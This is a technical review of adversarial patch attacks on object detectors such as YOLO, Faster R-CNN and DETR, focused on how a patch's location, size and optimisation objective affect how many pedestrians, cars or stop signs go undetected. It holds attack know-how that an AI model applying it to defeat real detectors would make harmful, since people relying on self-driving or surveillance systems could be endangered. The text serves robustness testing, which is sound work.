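# Finding the most damaging location for an adversarial patch against an object detector

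## How patch attacks on object detectors work

An object detector is a computer vision model that labels each object it finds in an image and draws a rectangle around it. Self-driving cars, surveillance systems and robots rely on object detectors. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image that an attacker fills with a pattern designed to make the model fail. In a physical attack, the patch would be a printed sheet or a sticker in the camera's view. Most research has focused on the pattern, but the same pattern can do more harm in one part of a scene than in another. A tester who wants to know how badly a detector can fail therefore has to choose the patch's location as well as its pattern.

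### What a detector outputs, and how far a patch reaches

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box (the coordinates of a rectangle), a class such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some detectors also compute an objectness score, which estimates whether a box contains any object at all (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). An attack on an image classifier has to change only the one label given to the whole picture, whereas an attack on a detector has to deal with many candidate boxes across the image, each with its own score.

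Detectors find those candidates in different ways. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, first slides a small window over its feature map, the grid of numbers that its convolutional layers compute from the image. At each position it scores nine boxes of preset shapes, called anchors, and keeps those that probably contain something. A second network then classifies each remaining region and adjusts its box. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD skip the proposal step. The original YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes and scores for every cell in one pass. Most detectors of both kinds finish with non-maximum suppression, which deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. The transformer detector DETR, which Facebook introduced in 2020, predicts a set of boxes directly, without anchors or non-maximum suppression. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that transformer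 detectors lack the region proposals, anchors and objectness scores that early attacks on convolutional detectors targeted.

How far a patch's effect reaches depends on the detector's architecture. In a convolutional network, each value in the feature map depends on a limited window of pixels, called its receptive field, and a patch outside that window cannot change the value. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) explains that a small patch can still disturb the detection of objects some distance away, because modern detectors have large receptive fields and use the surrounding scenery as evidence. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage ones, and attribute this partly to the smaller receptive field of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector.

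Attention layers, which transformers use, let each region of an image draw information from every other region, however distant. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each region. It compares each query with all the keys, converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. If the key at the patch resembles every query, the patch takes weight away from the rest of the image. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) tested this on DETR with 100 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday scenes. They fixed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels near the top-left corner, where it covered less than 0.64% of the image, and optimised its pattern both to suppress detections and to capture attention. The mean average precision of one DETR version (an accuracy score out of 100, explained below)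 fell from 54.41 to 2.07. They excluded boxes lying mostly under the patch, so the loss came from objects elsewhere. When they used an ordinary attack objective for a patch of the same size and position, the score fell only to 31.76.

Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023) found a milder effect in a more casual test, described in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*. They pasted adversarial stickers of random size at random positions, and a sticker that touched no object left DETR's other detections unharmed. The difference is probably due to the pattern on the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised their patches specifically to capture attention, and even their patches had much less effect when optimised with the ordinary objective.

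A detector's family does not predict how well it will withstand a patch attack. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, attacked 11 undefended detectors with patches on pedestrians. Average precision for people under attack was 4.56 out of 100 for the transformer DDETR and 46.37 for Faster R-CNN, while one-stage detectors ranged from 14.66 (CenterNet) to 65.14 (YOLOv7). MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, used a different attack and found nearly the reverse order of vulnerability. Their attack succeeded on 89.7% of images against Faster R-CNN, 77.5% against the one-stage YOLOv5 and 59.1% against the transformer YOLOS.

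### Measuring the damage

A detector produces many more boxes than its user needs, most of them with low scores, so the user sets a confidence threshold and discards the boxes below it. To check a remaining box, a tester compares it with one drawn by a person, using intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the drawn box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 20 pixels to the right, they share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their intersection over union is 0.67. A common rule accepts a box if this value is above 0.5 and the class is correct.

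The false negative rate is the share of real objects that get no acceptable box. The attack success rate is computed only over objects or images that the model handles correctly without the patch, and is the share of those that it gets wrong with the patch. To compute average precision (AP), the tester lowers the confidence threshold step by step, recording precision (the share of output boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found) at each step. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes and, on COCO, over several overlap requirements too. Researchers report these scores on a scale of either 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

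Suppose a test set contains ten pedestrians and the confidence threshold is 0.5. Without a patch, the detector gives eight of them a correct box, each scoring 0.9, misses the other two entirely, and outputs no false boxes. Patch A lowers five of the eight scores to 0.3. Patch B does the same and also produces five "person" boxes on empty pavement, each scoring 0.6.

| | No patch | Patch A | Patch B |
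|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found at threshold 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Attack success rate | n/a | 62.5% (5 of 8) | 62.5% (5 of 8) |
| Average precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | about 0.57 |

Patch A hides five people from any system running at that threshold, but AP stays the same because the boxes around them, though lower in confidence, are still correct and no false box outranks them. Patch B lowers AP by causing false pedestrian detections, which the attack success rate does not count. A tester who reports only one of these measures can therefore rank two patches or locations wrongly.

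MohajerAnsari and colleagues count an attack on an image as successful only if the score of the image's original top class drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. By that rule, an attack that lowered a lone pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.3 would count as a failure.

### The patch equation

Pasting a patch into an image takes one line of algebra:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked image, p is an array holding the pattern, m is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern replaces the original pixels where m is 1 and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) gives the equation in this form for image classifiers. It also applies to detectors because it describes only the image. The attacker then looks for the m and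 p that maximise a loss L(f(x′), y), which measures how far the model f's output is from the true answer y.

The mask specifies the patch's shape and location. Once the tester has fixed the shape, the coordinates of the patch's upper-left corner determine the mask. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) use these coordinates to move patches on faces in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*. Choosing a location therefore means choosing one mask from a finite list. If a patch of 40 by 40 pixels may go anywhere in an image of 416 by 416, the list has 377 × 377 = 142,129 masks.

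Finding a good p is comparatively easy for an attacker who can compute gradients. Where m is 1, a slight change to a value of p changes the attacked image by the same amount, so the chain rule gives the direction that increases the loss for each pixel in the patch. The attacker takes many small steps in those directions.

The loss has no such slope with respect to the patch's location. A patch whose corner is at column 120 can move to column 121 but not to column 120.1, so the loss is defined only at whole-pixel positions and has no derivative. Allowing fractional coordinates and rounding them does not help. Columns 120.1 and 120.4 both round to 120 and give the same image, so the slope between them is zero. At 120.5 the patch jumps a whole pixel and the slope does not exist.

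*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) describes both rounding to whole pixels and an alternative, bilinear interpolation, which makes each output pixel a weighted blend of its neighbours. With interpolation, a patch shifted by 0.3 of a pixel covers the pixel at its trailing edge at 70% strength. The weights change gradually with the patch's coordinate, so a gradient can be computed for it. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (Li and Ji, 2021) applied this idea to patches against classifiers by letting the mask m take values between 0 and 1. The resulting gradient is still local, because it depends on differences between positions a pixel apart and gives no direct information about the far side of the image.

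### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker may want a detector to miss an object, give it the wrong class, or detect one that is not there. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) calls these object-vanishing, object-mislabeling and object-fabrication attacks; Zheng and colleagues call the first kind hiding attacks and the last appearing attacks. Each aim needs its own loss. For example, the attacker lowers the objectness or class scores of the boxes around a person to hide that person, and raises the scores of boxes where nobody stands to produce a false detection. The most damaging patch location may differ from one aim to another.

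A universal patch is one pattern meant to work on many images, while an image-specific patch is optimised for a single image. Liu, Levine and colleagues describe an attack tailored to both image and location as strictly stronger than a universal one. This follows from the definitions, because an attacker who can tailor the pattern can always use the universal one instead. However, the universal patch is the more realistic threat on a street, because an attacker cannot reprint a sticker for every video frame.

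Attackers also differ in what they can observe. An attacker with white-box access can compute gradients through the model. An attacker with score-only access can submit images but sees only the resulting detections and their confidence scores. They can estimate useful changes to the patch by trial and error, or optimise it on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on a model or view not used in the search.

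Any patch that works in a file may still fail in front of a camera, where angle, distance and light vary. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this through expectation over transformation. They optimise the average result over a chosen distribution T of simulated changes:

maximise over p: E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ L(f(t(x′)), y) ]

At every step the algorithm draws fresh random transformations t, applies them to the attacked image, and averages the gradients. The researchers tested the method on an image classifier with a 3D-printed turtle whose surface colours they had optimised. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. It labelled a printed baseball as the intended "espresso" less often, in 59 photographs. The method covers only the changes that the tester simulates,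 and a wider range of changes generally requires a stronger pattern. MohajerAnsari and colleagues warn that improvement in the average may not match success on the plain camera view, and they report the two separately.

### From the 2017 patch to the search for a location

The adversarial patch in its present form dates from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). They used expectation over transformation to optimise a universal pattern against image classifiers. At each step they pasted the patch at a random place, size and angle in a random image, so location was one of the variables they averaged over. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

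Brown and colleagues predicted that a detector would label their 2017 patch a toaster, but that the patch would not affect the detector's output for the rest of the image. In *DPatch* (2018), Liu, Yang and colleagues confirmed that Faster R-CNN, which classifies some 20,000 regions per image, still recognised every object beside that patch. They then built a patch that defeated detectors by attacking bounding boxes and classes together. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that kept YOLO v2 from detecting a target object at distances of up to 30 feet. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) counts this as the first physical patch attack on a detector.

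Most of this early work placed the patch at a fixed or random position. Averaging over random positions favours a pattern that works reasonably well everywhere, and the average can look harmless even when the patch is very damaging at one position. In 2020, Rao and colleagues therefore optimised the patch's location along with its pattern, shifting the patch a few pixels at a time. They attacked classifiers, as did Li and Ji a year later. Wei and colleagues then showed on 1,000 face images that location and pattern should be chosen together, because a pattern optimised at one spot on a face tended to succeed only near that spot. By 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues were choosing location, pattern and patch size together in attacks on object detectors, with access only to the detectors' output scores.

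## Whether location matters for a detector

Searching for the worst location multiplies the time a test takes. In *Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022), optimising a universal pattern for a single position took about 31 hours on one graphics card, so the same work at 16 positions would take about three weeks. The search is worthwhile only if the damage varies a lot with location, and two early studies of detectors suggest that it does not.

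### The case against searching

To make DPatch, Liu and colleagues replaced the true boxes in an image with one box around the patch, gave that box a class of their choice, and adjusted the patch's pixels until the detector reported the patch as the only object, with that class. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels in the top-left corner, with the class "tv", lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10 to 0.98 on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes.

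To test whether location matters, Liu and colleagues optimised two more patches of the same size, both with the class "bike". One stayed in the corner, while the other moved to a new random position at every training step. The mAP fell to 25.14 with the corner patch and to 25.51 with the randomly placed one, and no class's AP differed by more than one point between the two. They concluded that an attacker can put the patch anywhere, reasoning that Faster R-CNN proposes regions across the whole image and YOLO processes the whole image at once, so both will process the patch wherever it is.

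Patch size mattered almost as little. Patches with the class "cow" left an mAP of 0.38 at 20 pixels wide, 0.36 at 40 pixels and 0.29 at 80. The patterns also transferred between detectors. One optimised on YOLO lowered Faster R-CNN to 1.72, and one optimised on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO from 65.70 to 0.02. Changing the dataset weakened the attack more. When the detectors were trained on Pascal VOC, patterns optimised on COCO left Faster R-CNN at 28.00 and YOLO at 24.34, while patterns optimised on Pascal VOC left them at 2.90 and 0.00. If these results held in general, a tester could optimise one pattern and paste it in a corner without searching for the best location.

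However, Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found a serious flaw in DPatch. Its optimisation let pixel values, which set the brightness of each colour, go outside their valid range, usually 0 to 1, so no printer or camera could reproduce the patch. When they kept the values within the range, DPatch lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 only from 55.4 to 39.6. Out-of-range values can produce very large numbers inside a network, which may be why size and location seemed to make so little difference.

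Lee and Kolter then built a stronger patch with legal colours. They dropped the artificial box and maximised the detector's ordinary training loss on the true boxes, so that every object in the image contributed to the loss. At each step they varied the patch's rotation, brightness and size (80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416 by 416 image) and moved it to a random position. On the full COCO validation set, again with random positions, the patch lowered the mAP from 55.4 to 13.8, and from 40.9 to 7.2 at a confidence threshold of 0.5, a common setting for real-time use.

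Some of those random positions must have covered objects, so the scores do not isolate the patch's effect on objects it does not cover. The webcam demonstration does isolate this effect, because a printed patch made YOLOv3 miss objects that it did not touch. But Lee and Kolter describe their patch as only "somewhat invariant" to location, and it had less influence on objects farther away. When they put it at the side of the scene, they had to enlarge it to suppress distant objects, and it still did not suppress the most confident detections.

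Neither study measured how much the damage varied between positions. For random placement, both report a single mAP over a test set in which the patch was in a different place in each image. Suppose a patch lowered the score to 0 at one position in ten and to 28 at the others. The overall score would be roughly 25, much like the DPatch result, but a tester who found the most damaging positions could lower it to 0.

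### How a patch affects objects it does not touch

In a convolutional detector, the receptive field sets the outer limit. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gives a formula for the number of features that a patch can corrupt, which applies along each axis of the feature map:

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Here p is the patch width, r is the receptive field width, s is the stride (the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring receptive fields), and the brackets mean rounding up. An image 416 pixels wide with a stride of 32 gives a feature map 13 columns wide. If the receptive field is 50 pixels wide, a 40-pixel patch can change at most 3 of the 13 columns. If the receptive field is 400 pixels wide, the formula gives 14, so the same patch can change the whole map.

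That second figure is a maximum, which the patch reaches only near the middle of the image. A receptive field 400 pixels wide extends 200 pixels to either side of its centre. A 40-pixel patch in the top-left corner therefore falls inside the receptive fields of only 49 of the map's 169 positions, those in both the first 7 rows and the first 7 columns, while the same patch in the centre falls inside all 169. The patch's influence also tends to fade towards the edge of a receptive field, because pixels there feed into the result through far fewer paths than pixels near the middle.

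A distant patch can do harm because detectors use an object's surroundings to help identify it. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and colleagues used this to attack YOLOv2 on Pascal VOC with corner patches that overlapped no object of the class they wanted to hide. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels, optimised separately for each image, lowered the mean AP of the attacked class from 76.04 to 55.42. The drop ranged from 5 points for dining tables to 35 points for trains.

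A patch can also make a detector miss an object without changing what the network computes at the object's location. Two-stage detectors pass only their top-ranked proposals to the second stage, so a patch that creates enough high-scoring false proposals can displace a correct one. Liu and colleagues found that the candidate regions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN were spread across clean images but concentrated around the patch in attacked ones.

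Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, deliberately attacked the ranking. They altered small regions of background to lower the scores of correct boxes, shift those boxes, and raise the scores of false ones. This worsened the performance of all 13 detectors they tried. Their alterations were too faint for a person to notice, so the results do not show what a printed patch would do. They still took distance into account, grouping neighbouring objects before choosing regions to alter, because one region can disrupt several objects only if it is close to all of them.

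The dense attention in DETR has no such distance limit. Lovisotto and colleagues, whose corner patch nearly disabled DETR, traced how the damage spread. They replaced a single entry in the attacked image's feature map, out of at least 625, with its value from the clean image. The mAP rose from 2.07 to 48.85, close to the clean score of 54.41. Almost all the damage had passed through that one entry at the patch, which the rest of the image attended to. The same replacement raised the mAP only from 31.76 to 33.35 for a pattern optimised with the ordinary objective.

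Some later transformer detectors, including Deformable DETR and DINO, replace dense attention with deformable attention. Each query reads the feature map at only a few points, for example four, whose positions the network predicts. As *Corrupting Attention* notes, this breaks the assumption that one entry can attract every query. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that the dense-attention attack did little to Deformable DETR, even with larger patches.

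They then optimised patterns to redirect the points, either towards the patch or towards a second patch that carried the harmful pattern. On 40 test images, these attacks brought AP to 0 with patches covering less than 0.4% of the image. Location mattered again, as patches spread evenly over the image did more damage than patches scattered at random. Alam and colleagues explain that even spacing puts every part of the image within reach of a patch.

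### How the effect fades with distance and size

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested the claim that a patch works anywhere. They used Lee and Kolter's method to make a patch for YOLOv3, and pasted it at many positions in an image of an indoor scene containing a tennis racket, a bottle, a cup and other objects. The patch was a quarter as wide as the image. It suppressed detection of the racket only when it was nearby, and had no effect once its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. A printed copy moved around the real scene also did more damage at close range. The 400-pixel distance is not a general limit, because the study covers one scene and the distance depends on the size of the patch, the resolution of the image and the object.

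Newer attacks also weaken with distance from the target. In *SwitchPatch* (2025), a separate trigger near a stop sign switches the patch's effect. The attack's success rate against YOLOv5 fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as the trigger moved away from the sign, and the trigger's influence became negligible beyond 30 centimetres. The paper suggests that this happened because the receptive field is limited and because the position varied too little while the pattern was optimised. For aerial images, *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) reports that altering a target's surroundings works better when the altered area is larger and closer to the target.

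Small patches have less reach, and they gain more from a pattern made for the particular image. Saha and colleagues measured both effects with their corner patches on YOLOv2:

| Patch width | AP lost, image-specific pattern | AP lost, universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 75 pixels | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 pixels | 20.6 | 20.6 |

At 100 pixels the universal pattern did as much damage as patterns tailored to each image, but at 50 pixels it was almost harmless, at least from the corner. A tester who tried only that corner could wrongly conclude that the detector resists small patches, even though the same patch might have hidden an object if placed beside it.

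The model's architecture affects how much the patch's position matters. Lovisotto and colleagues tested image classifiers on 1,000 photographs with a 16 by 16 pixel patch in a corner or in the centre, optimising a new pattern for each position. The convolutional network ResNet50 classified 49.0% of the photographs correctly with the patch in the corner but only 31.1% with it in the centre. The vision transformer DeiT-B, under the attack that targets attention, classified 13.1% correctly with the patch in the corner and 11.7% with it in the centre. Photographs for classification usually show their subject near the middle, so the centre is often the position closest to the object, but a street scene with pedestrians at both edges has no obvious best position.

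### Location during training and location during the attack

An attacker can place a patch in one set of positions while optimising its pattern and in another when using it. Pavlitskaya and colleagues varied the two separately on YOLOv3, with universal patches of 100 by 100 pixels in COCO images of 416 by 416. Their success rate, which differs from the usual attack success rate, is the percentage drop in the number of objects detected when the adversarial patch replaces a plain white patch in the same place. If the detector finds eight objects with the white patch and two with the adversarial one, the success rate for that image is 75%. The comparison with a white patch keeps objects that the patch merely covers from counting as successes.

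They tried three ways of placing the patch during training: always in the centre, inside a window that started at the centre and grew, and at random anywhere in the image.

| Position during training | Position during the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Centre | 95% |
| Centre | One pixel away | about 18% |
| Growing window | Varied | 68.3% |
| Random | Varied | 72.1% |

When the researchers also gave each image in a training batch its own position, the growing window reached 69.2% and random placement 73.5%. Both methods clearly beat a fixed position when the patch was placed elsewhere. Their ranking is less certain, because runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 3.75 points. The gap widened when the researchers prepared patterns for printing by also varying colour, rotation and size. Average success was then 35.8% with the growing window and 56.1%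 with random placement.

The attack probably collapses after a shift of one pixel because of the network's stride. The network samples the image on a coarse grid, so a one-pixel shift changes how the pattern lines up with every later layer, and a pattern optimized at only one alignment can depend on it completely. No patch would stay aligned to the pixel in front of a camera, so the 95% figure applies to attacks on image files and is weak evidence of how well a printed patch would work.

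The result also means that a tester who slid the centre-trained pattern across an image would find the centre by far the most damaging location, simply because the pattern was trained there. A map of damage by location is informative only if the pattern was trained equally at all positions or optimised afresh at each one.

Even a fair map can understate the worst case. The randomly trained pattern reached about 73%, some 20 points below the pattern made for the centre. Part of that gap exists because the randomly trained pattern has to work everywhere, but part may exist because the centre is a better place to attack from. Testing the randomly trained pattern at the centre alone would separate the two causes, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues do not report that result.

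A general pattern is not always much less effective than patterns made for specific positions. Alam and colleagues optimised one pattern to work at several positions against Deformable DETR, and it did about as well as separate patterns. However, they used only a few known positions, which is much less demanding than covering the whole image.

This makes the DPatch comparison look weaker. Liu and colleagues tested the corner-trained patch in the corner and the randomly trained patch at random positions. They did not move the corner patch or optimise a patch for any other fixed location, so they could not have found a more damaging location than the corner.

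### Tests on newer detectors

Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and YOLOv3 from 2018. Researchers have since tested patches on newer detectors, but they usually fix the location in advance. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) puts the patch at the centre of a person's box in about half of cases, scaled to half the box's shorter side, and sometimes adds a copy at a random position in the image. It keeps the random seed fixed so that test images differ only in the pattern. This is a sensible way to compare patterns, but it doesn't show which position is most damaging.

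*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) also places its patches inside the boxes of the target objects. Its attack lowers the highest class score because recent versions of YOLO no longer compute an objectness score. Anyone repeating the older location experiments on these versions would need to make a similar change, because the attack in *Suppress with a Patch* lowered objectness. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), a study of an image classifier, criticizes evaluations more broadly because most assume a fixed placement.

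The location-aware attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues is an exception, and it suggests that a search can take few calls to the detector. Against YOLOv5 it needed a median of 49, including those used to adjust the pattern and its size. Because the attack changed location, pattern and size together, the results do not show how much of its success came from location.

### When to search

The time needed to compare locations depends mostly on whether the pattern has to change with the location. Testing a finished pattern takes one run of the detector per position and image, so a grid of 100 positions on 100 images takes 10,000 runs, which a modern graphics card can finish in minutes. Optimising a new universal pattern for every position can take days or weeks. A tester therefore nearly always has time for a coarse check with a finished pattern, and should save the longer search for cases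 where the evidence suggests a large gain.

| Patch and detector | Suggested search |
|---|---|
| Image-specific pattern, any detector except as in the last row | Search, and optimise the pattern again at each promising location |
| Universal pattern covering less than about 2% of the image, convolutional detector or deformable attention | Search, with many candidates on and beside the objects |
| Universal pattern covering more than about 6% of the image, convolutional detector or deformable attention | Check a coarse grid, and go further only if the results vary |
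| Pattern optimised to capture attention, detector with dense attention | Check a few positions, such as a corner, the centre and a place beside an object |

For patches covering 2% to 6% of the image, the coarse grid is the natural place to start. The two thresholds come from Pavlitskaya and colleagues, whose patches succeeded less than half the time when under 60 pixels wide (2.1% of the image) and more than 90% of the time at 100 pixels (5.8%). They tested only eight images with YOLOv3, so the percentages are a rough guide for other detectors. The advice for dense attention is also tentative, because it relies on a comparison of corner and centre placement that used classifiers rather than detectors.

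The one-pixel result shows why the coarse check needs a pattern trained at random positions. The check should include positions near objects and positions far from all of them, since even the large patch that Schack and colleagues used stopped working at a distance. The tester should repeat the check with patterns from several random seeds. If the gap between the best and worst positions is no larger than the differences between seeds, which reached 3.75 points for Pavlitskaya and colleagues, a finer search with that kind of pattern is unlikely to be worthwhile.

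## Setting the allowed locations, the objective and the baselines

A search can find only the worst of the locations the tester allows, and "worst" depends on how the tester measures damage. The tester makes both choices before the search starts. The tester also needs baselines, because some location will look bad by chance. Zheng and colleagues list inconsistent patch placement as one reason published tests of defences are hard to compare.

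### Where the patch may go

The allowed set should contain the locations where a real attacker could put a patch. Locations on the object are available to someone who owns, wears or carries it. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked the detector YOLOv2 with a patch about 40 centimetres wide that a person holds in front of the body. They optimised the pattern only at the centre of the person's bounding box. In the failed test images they show, the patch was off-centre.

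Locations beside the object represent an attacker who controls the ground or a nearby wall but cannot touch the object. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of access using YOLOv3 and overhead images of cars, with either a sheet on the car's roof or three strips on the ground around the car. The strips had a printed area of about 1.9 square metres and the roof sheet about 1.0, so the comparison does not separate the effect of location from that of size.

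An attacker who leaves a poster in a public place may not know what will be near it or where the camera will be. In this case, the allowed set is the whole scene. The dataset *APRICOT* (2019) contains photographs of printed patches at arbitrary places in real scenes.

In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021) put the patch on the camera lens to represent an attacker who can handle the camera, for example in the supply chain, but never goes near the objects. Their patch was transparent paper with eight blurry coloured ovals. The scene shows through it, so the patch equation holds with mask values between 0 and 1 (at most 0.4 in their main tests). They optimised each oval's position, size, shape and colour, using continuous coordinates so they could compute gradients. A lens patch stays at the same image coordinates while objects move behind it, so its location has to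 work wherever the objects appear.

A tester can also sort locations by their distance from the object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) calls a location "over" if any patch pixel falls inside the object's box. A location is "far" if the gap between the patch and the object is more than 10% of the image's height vertically and more than 10% of its width horizontally. Every other location is "close". *DetectorGuard* uses the same three groups and lets the attacker pick the best location within each.

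ObjectSeeker is a defence that runs a detector on many copies of the image, each with one side masked out. For some objects, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no pattern at any location in a given set will hide the object from the defended detector. With the detector YOLOR, the Pascal VOC photographs and a square patch covering 1% of the image, they could prove this for 58.9% of objects against far patches, 46.7% against close ones and 18.0% against patches over the object. Allowing every location also gave 18.0%. Enlarging the patch to 10% of the image lowered the percentage for patches over the object but barely changed the other two. These figures describe a defence designed to contain a patch's influence, so distant locations may matter more for an ordinary detector.

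Enlarging the set of allowed locations cannot reduce the worst-case damage, because all the old locations remain available. The measured damage will therefore tend to be higher when the set includes the object's surface than when it doesn't, even on the same detector. Testers should report results for each set separately. They should also exclude locations where the patch covers the whole object because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, nobody can detect a completely hidden object. Rao and colleagues applied a similar restriction to classifiers by keeping patches out of the centre of the image.

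### What counts as damage

Suppose the detector outputs boxes with scores s<sub>j</sub> and classes c<sub>j</sub> for the attacked image. The simplest objective concerns one object of class c, and the tester looks for the location that makes this value smallest:

highest remaining confidence = max { s<sub>j</sub> : c<sub>j</sub> = c and box j overlaps the object }

MohajerAnsari and colleagues drop the overlap condition and take the highest score for the class anywhere in the image. If the image contains several pedestrians, the attack has to lower all their scores. Their objective also doesn't account for what replaces the original class. In one of their examples, the detector first labels a boat correctly with a score of 0.91, then labels it a cat with a score of 0.92. The boat score has dropped sharply, but a system that steers around any obstacle would still have an object to avoid. A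 tester who wants to know whether an object can go undetected should take the maximum score over all classes.

A second objective adds up the errors on all objects:

summed loss = Σ<sub>i</sub> L<sub>i</sub>

Here L<sub>i</sub> measures how badly the detector handles object i. *Segment and Complete*, a defence paper by Liu and colleagues, uses the whole training loss of Faster R-CNN, which combines classification and box errors from both stages.

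The third objective is the drop in average precision:

AP drop = AP without the patch − AP with the patch

AP changes in jumps, when correct and false boxes swap places in the ranking, so it provides no useful gradient. It is also very coarse on a single image. Testers therefore often search with one of the other objectives and report AP afterwards.

These objectives can favour different locations. Suppose an image contains three pedestrians, each with a score of 0.90, and the tester is most concerned with pedestrian 1, who is crossing the road. The loss for each pedestrian is −ln(score).

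| | Beside pedestrian 1 | Between the pedestrians | On a distant wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the three pedestrians | 0.10, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| False "person" boxes | none | none | three, each 0.90 |
| Highest remaining confidence, pedestrian 1 | **0.10** | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Summed loss | 2.63 | **2.75** | 0.67 |
| AP drop | 0 | 0 | **0.62** |

Each objective gives a different best location. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the patch beside pedestrian 1 hides one person, the patch between the pedestrians hides all three, and the patch on the wall hides nobody. The summed loss is also sensitive to differences that may not matter in use. If the first score in the left-hand column were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the loss there would rise to 3.32 and that location would rank first, although the detector would still miss only one person.

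The same disagreement occurs in real tests. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested Du and colleagues' two designs, the roof patch and the strips around the car, on image files. The strips lowered the cars' objectness scores by 85.5% on average, compared with 72.6% for the roof patch. But the roof patch did slightly more damage to mAP, reducing it to 5.98 out of 100, compared with 7.46 for the strips. Objectness reduction covers only the boxes for real cars, while mAP also counts misplaced and false boxes.

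The choice of measure also affects conclusions about patterns. Woo and Lee conclude from the objectness scores that simulating bad weather while optimising a pattern does not help, but the simulation made all three designs more damaging as measured by mAP.

Even at a fixed location, a patch's effect depends on the objective used to optimise its pattern. Thys and colleagues tested three objectives with the patch at the centre of the person. YOLOv2 still found 26% of people when they minimised the objectness score, 39% when they minimised the product of the objectness and class scores, and 78% when they minimised the class score alone. A tester who minimised only the class score could therefore mistake a dangerous location for a safe one.

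Some attackers also want the detector to keep finding other objects. Zolfi and colleagues wanted to hide only stop signs, so they added a penalty for changing the scores of other classes. They tested the lens patch by filming driving videos on a screen through it. YOLOv5 missed 42% of the stop signs and 22% of the other objects. A plain red film over the lens made it miss 93% of the signs, but also 83% of everything else. If only missed signs counted, the red film would be the better attack. A count of missed signs also leaves out how late the detector finds a sign. In most scenes with the optimised patch, the detector eventually found the sign, but so late that a car would have had little time to respond.

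### The location problem in three forms

Let A be the allowed set, x′(ℓ, p) the image x with pattern p pasted at location ℓ, and D the damage according to the chosen objective. For one image, the problem is:

maximise over ℓ in A and p: D(x′(ℓ, p))

If the pattern is already finished, the tester keeps p fixed and varies only ℓ. For N images that share one location and one pattern, the problem becomes:

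maximise over ℓ in A and p: (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> D(x′<sub>i</sub>(ℓ, p))

The tester has to specify whether "the same location" means the same image coordinates, as with a patch on the camera lens, or the same place relative to each object, such as the centre of a person's chest.

Finding one location for all images is different from finding the worst location in each image and averaging the results. Suppose there are two images, and a patch on the left hides the object only in the first, while a patch on the right hides it only in the second. An attacker who can choose a location for each image succeeds every time, while one who must use the same location succeeds half the time. The success rate with a separate location for each image can never be lower than the rate with one shared location, and testers should not compare one with the other.

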